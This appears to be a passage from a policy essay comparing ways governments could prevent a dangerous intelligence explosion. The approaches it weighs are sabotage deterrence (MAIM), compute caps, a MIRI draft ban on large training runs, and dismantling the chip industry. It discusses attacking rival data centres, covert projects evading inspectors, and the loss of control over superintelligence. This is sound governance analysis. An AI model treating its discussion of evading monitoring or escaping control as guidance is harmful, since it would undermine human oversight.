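Governments could probably get protection similar to that of mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) and leave less to decide in an emergency, but they would have to give up more beforehand. They could limit the number of chips, ban large training runs, or dismantle the chip industry before anyone started an intelligence explosion. Without an agreement, they could still threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They would give up little in advance, but they would leave even more to decide in an emergency than under MACD.

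### Sabotage without an agreement

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in March 2025, relies on the threat of sabotage, so no government has to promise anything. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. The three therefore expect rivals to sabotage a project to build it before it gets that far, perhaps by corrupting a training run at first and bombing the data centre if that fails. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance. The three think this form of deterrence is already emerging, and want governments to make it safer by telling each other what they would attack and how they would escalate.

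MAIM's main attraction is that it can start without a treaty. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that AI projects are easy targets because their data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block their hardware supplies for months or years. MAIM also has milder options than MACD. Under MAIM, China could spoil one American training run and keep its own data centres, at least until the United States responded.

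Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective, such as an unmistakable attack and a near-certain ability to retaliate. They find four of them missing for AI and the other three doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence is the wrong test, because a saboteur acts to prevent something, as the United States has tried to prevent an Iranian bomb, and so does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. They are right, but a saboteur still has to detect the project, decide that it has gone too far and face the reaction.

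In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways a state could misjudge a rival's AI project. American officials might order an attack because China was stockpiling chips, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design because they were watching chips and buildings. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it had developed for much less than its American competitors were spending. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, and that states worried about sabotage would have a reason to accept inspections. The first point is true but doesn't make the threat any more effective. The second is more useful, although two governments that inspect each other's data centres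 are already some way towards an agreement like Plan A.

Wildeford and Delaney also see no clear point at which sabotage should begin. An American company could automate slightly more of its research each month, and no single month's progress would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human involvement. They add that vague threats can work too. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threat by taking down the power grid. But AI companies gain from every piece of research they automate, whereas nobody profits from nearly wrecking a power grid. The companies would therefore keep moving towards the line, and a rival would have to judge repeatedly whether they had crossed it.

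The same nuclear threat gives China a reason to hold back. Wildeford and Delaney point to the Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments realise what superintelligence could do. They also suggest that a saboteur start with small attacks, to show that it is serious and leave time for talks. That is probably the best answer available, but small attacks may do little damage, and large ones would still be acts of war against a nuclear power.

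In a later analysis for the think tank IAPS, Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work, so by his estimates it would probably fail a government that relied on it alone.

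David Abecassis, another critic, objects that fully automated research could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. That may be right for today's hardware, but MAIM does not stop countries from building more chips. If the threat of sabotage deterred everyone from automating research until 2033, while compute grew as fast as in Plan A, an intelligence explosion that once needed a year would need about two weeks by Davidson's figures. A longer period of deterrence would therefore leave a saboteur less time to act.

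An attacker would also gain less time as chip production grew. If it destroyed 90% of a country's chips but not the supply of new ones, deliveries would replace the lost chips in about five months at the fivefold annual growth that Plan A assumes for the early 2030s. At 2.2-fold growth, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, replacing them would take about ten months. To prevent this recovery, the attacker would have to keep bombing or also destroy the fabs, and most of the fabs for the leading chips are in Taiwan.

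When Plan A came out, Hendrycks complained that it devoted a section to compute destruction without mentioning MAIM, which he regards as the more general idea. He had told the group so before publication. The group called the omission an oversight and promised a footnote. He has a point, since both schemes depend on rivals being able to wreck each other's AI.

The important difference is that the owner consents, which makes cheating easier to see and a world war less likely under Plan A. But the country enforcing the deal also knows it will lose its own chips, while a saboteur can hope to keep them. MACD therefore makes the rival's chips easier to destroy but does not necessarily make a leader more willing to destroy them.

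### Fewer chips and slower software

In his article for Forethought, Davidson suggests never building the overhang. Governments would ban the construction of fabs and new compute, then let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, the race would run on roughly the hardware the world had when the ban began. An eight-day response would use up about 2% of an intelligence explosion that lasted a year. Under Plan A, Davidson expects the explosion to take two weeks in 2033, so the same response would use up more than half of it. The real advantage of the ban would be somewhat smaller, because software would keep improving and anyone who cheated in 2035 would start with better algorithms than those of 2030.

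Davidson would cap hardware first because that keeps more options open, though he is not sure it would be safer and suspects that the AI Futures Project isn't sure either. Over the next few years, governments should learn whether they can detect cheating and destroy data centres quickly, whether they can eliminate covert projects, and whether leaders would let AI systems make the decision to destroy. If governments cap hardware and the new software turns out to be too hard to align, they can lift the cap and build more chips, although that would take a while. It would be harder to correct the mistake of building the chips and then finding that destruction doesn't work, because governments would have to persuade everyone to scrap enormously valuable data centres and fabs.

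This is a good argument about chips but a weaker one about software, since Davidson's plan makes chips easier to reverse and software harder. If governments allowed ten years of software progress and then regretted it, they could ban the new methods but not remove them, and those methods would make any chips built afterwards more dangerous.

The main drawback of Davidson's alternative is that the AI might be less safe. With a fixed number of chips, companies would have to get more out of each one, and one likely way is to replace readable reasoning with neuralese. Under Plan A, highly capable models that people could still understand would work out how to make neuralese safe. Under Davidson's alternative, people would have to do this earlier, with help from weaker models. He accepts that this is "a big deal". He also mentions that an aligned AI might enforce a permanent ban on neuralese,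 but he worries that a world that depended on it might be unstable.

Software also leaks to covert projects more easily than chips do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling threefold a year. At that rate, a covert project with a thirtieth of the leading companies' compute could match the models those companies had at the start in about three years. If governments slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, it would take more than eight years. Davidson proposes better security to make theft harder, but the plan still depends on governments controlling the pace of research, which is harder to inspect than the construction of a fab.

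China would probably like the plan less than Plan A. A cap in 2030 would freeze China's share of the world's compute at about 8%, while Plan A would let it reach 20% by 2040. Davidson would count this as an advantage, because he wants to preserve more of the present balance between the United States and China. China would have to decide whether protection from an American intelligence explosion was worth staying so far behind in compute.

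### A ban on large training runs

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, propose stopping progress in hardware and software until people know how to build superintelligence safely. They expect this could take decades. Their 2025 draft agreement would let companies keep running existing models but would limit the number of arithmetic operations used in new training.

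| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

The upper limit is strict, at about a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they propose limiting computing instead.

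Governments would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored sites. This limit would reinforce the limit on operations, because a small group of unmonitored chips would compute slowly. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would also track new chips from the fab to the data centre, and governments could cap annual production.

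If one country suspected another of cheating, the usual sequence would be as follows:

1. The suspected country acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
2. If that does not settle the matter, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, can order an inspection. The country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.
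4. As a last resort, a country with credible evidence may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. The others agree beforehand not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

A country could skip the earlier steps in an emergency. That matters because the Council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. The last step might be the only one that worked against either of them, and it would require one nuclear power to attack another. In that case, the draft would have much the same weakness as MACD.

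But it would mean that leaders less often had to judge whether some new kind of AI was dangerous, because a training run is either above the limit or below it. If inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. A technical body could also pause a worrying run, and its director could immediately tighten the limits for 30 days without waiting for the Council. 1a3orn could not find agreed rules like these in Plan A.

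The low limit would also give an early warning. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use for their smaller example, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. If a dangerous model needed a thousand times as many, training it would take nearly four months. Inspectors who noticed the breach on the first day would have most of that time left to stop the training, even if people disagreed about how dangerous the finished model would be.

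That protection would weaken as algorithms improved. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a model that needed 10²⁴ operations when the agreement began would need only 10²² after about four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. A single discovery could have a similar effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required about sevenfold. They would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips. They would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, but they acknowledge that a project with a few people and ordinary computers could be hard to find.

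The draft would also restrict training much more tightly than use. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that running existing models could do little to advance superintelligence. They warned that once models could automate a large part of AI research, inspectors would also have to control what people used them for, which would be more intrusive. Models have improved a lot since then, so an agreement signed now would probably need those controls from the start. Scher and colleagues also say governments lack the political will for the agreement, and suggest introducing it in stages.

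### Dismantling the supply chain in advance

In April 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger proposed the simpler approach of getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would agree to this internationally and verify each other's compliance. They would compensate the companies and buy back stray chips, perhaps for more than they were worth. Krueger thinks this is feasible because only a few companies matter, and nearly all of them are in the United States or friendly countries. Consumers would lose AI services, but he thinks they would hardly notice a difference in their phones and laptops.

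After that, no president would have to decide within hours whether to destroy a rival's data centres, because neither country would have any. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a country a decade or more, and one LessWrong commenter guessed 10–20 years. Other governments would have years to notice the new factories and discuss them. They could try sanctions first and still have time for something else if those failed.

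One of the people behind Plan A replied that covert projects would then matter more. The half-million H100 equivalents the group imagines in a secret Chinese project would be a tiny part of global compute under Plan A, but they could be the largest AI cluster in the world once everyone else had given theirs up. No legitimate project would be ahead of it, and nobody would have advanced AI to help find it or defend against what it built. This objection is serious, because giving up chips would be safe only if inspectors found nearly all of them. But a secret project would struggle to replace chips that failed, since no fab would be making more, so it would benefit less clearly from waiting than under Plan A.

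Cost is the more obvious obstacle. Buying all the AI chips that existed around the end of 2025 would cost about $620 billion at that year's prices, excluding fabs and data centres. There could be ten times as many chips by 2029. Krueger himself warns that dismantling becomes less effective over time, as chips spread and downloadable models become more capable.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and decided against it. They wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and thought strong monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough to stop a country from cheating. Krueger's plan makes more sense to someone who doubts that governments would be willing to enforce the rules in a crisis.

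### How much each approach leaves to the emergency

Every approach needs someone to notice cheating, but some would leave governments years to do it and others only days.

| Approach | What people must notice, and how fast | What leaders must then decide | When most of the cost comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyability commitment | A breach or a dangerous advance, within days by 2033 | Whether to destroy both countries' new chips | During the emergency |
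| MAIM | The same, but mainly by spying | Whether to attack a rival that never agreed to it | During the emergency, mostly as a risk of war |
| Capped hardware and slow software | New chip production or research that moves too fast, probably within months | Whether to enforce the limits | Every year, as benefits from extra chips that nobody builds |
| Ban on large training runs | A run above the limit, hidden chips or banned research, probably within weeks or months | Whether to enforce a rule they have already agreed | Every year, as better AI that nobody develops |
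| Advance dismantling | Hidden chips or an attempt to rebuild, within years | Whether to stop the rebuilding | Before any emergency |

Dismantling the industry in advance would leave the least to do in an emergency, but the cost is certain, and governments would have to pay it while experts still disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion was possible. They might never find out whether it had been necessary. Deciding to destroy chips before anyone has cheated would be easier in some ways than deciding after catching a cheat, even though a leader who would hesitate then may seem even less likely to act earlier. The leader could take months to decide and ask the legislature to approve compensation, and the economy would not yet depend on AI as heavily as it would in the late 2030s.

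The choice depends on the chance of an emergency, as an invented example shows. Suppose that chance is 40%, an unstopped disaster does 100 points of harm, and destroying the chips in time does 10. If the commitment works half the time, the expected loss is 0.4 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10), or 22 points. If dismantling the industry beforehand would prevent 95% of disasters, the expected loss from the rest is 2 points. Dismantling is then the better choice as long as it does less than 20 points of harm, including the loss of AI's benefits.

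If the commitment worked 90% of the time, the loss from dismantling would have to be less than 5.6 points. If the commitment worked only half the time but the chance of an emergency was 5%, the limit would be 2.5 points. People who think an intelligence explosion is unlikely therefore have good reason to reject Krueger's plan, even if they expect leaders to hesitate in a crisis.

Governments could also combine a destroyability commitment with limits on chips or training. Scher and colleagues' monitoring rules allow remote off-switches but do not require them. To make it harder for a country to leave the agreement, they suggest giving the United States and China switches that would permanently shut off each other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries. These methods are close to Plan A's, but they would apply to far fewer chips. A leader would lose less by destroying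 those chips, and have more time to decide, than a leader facing the overhang of the late 2030s. However, both countries would give up the wealth and safety research that Kokotajlo hopes to get from the extra chips.
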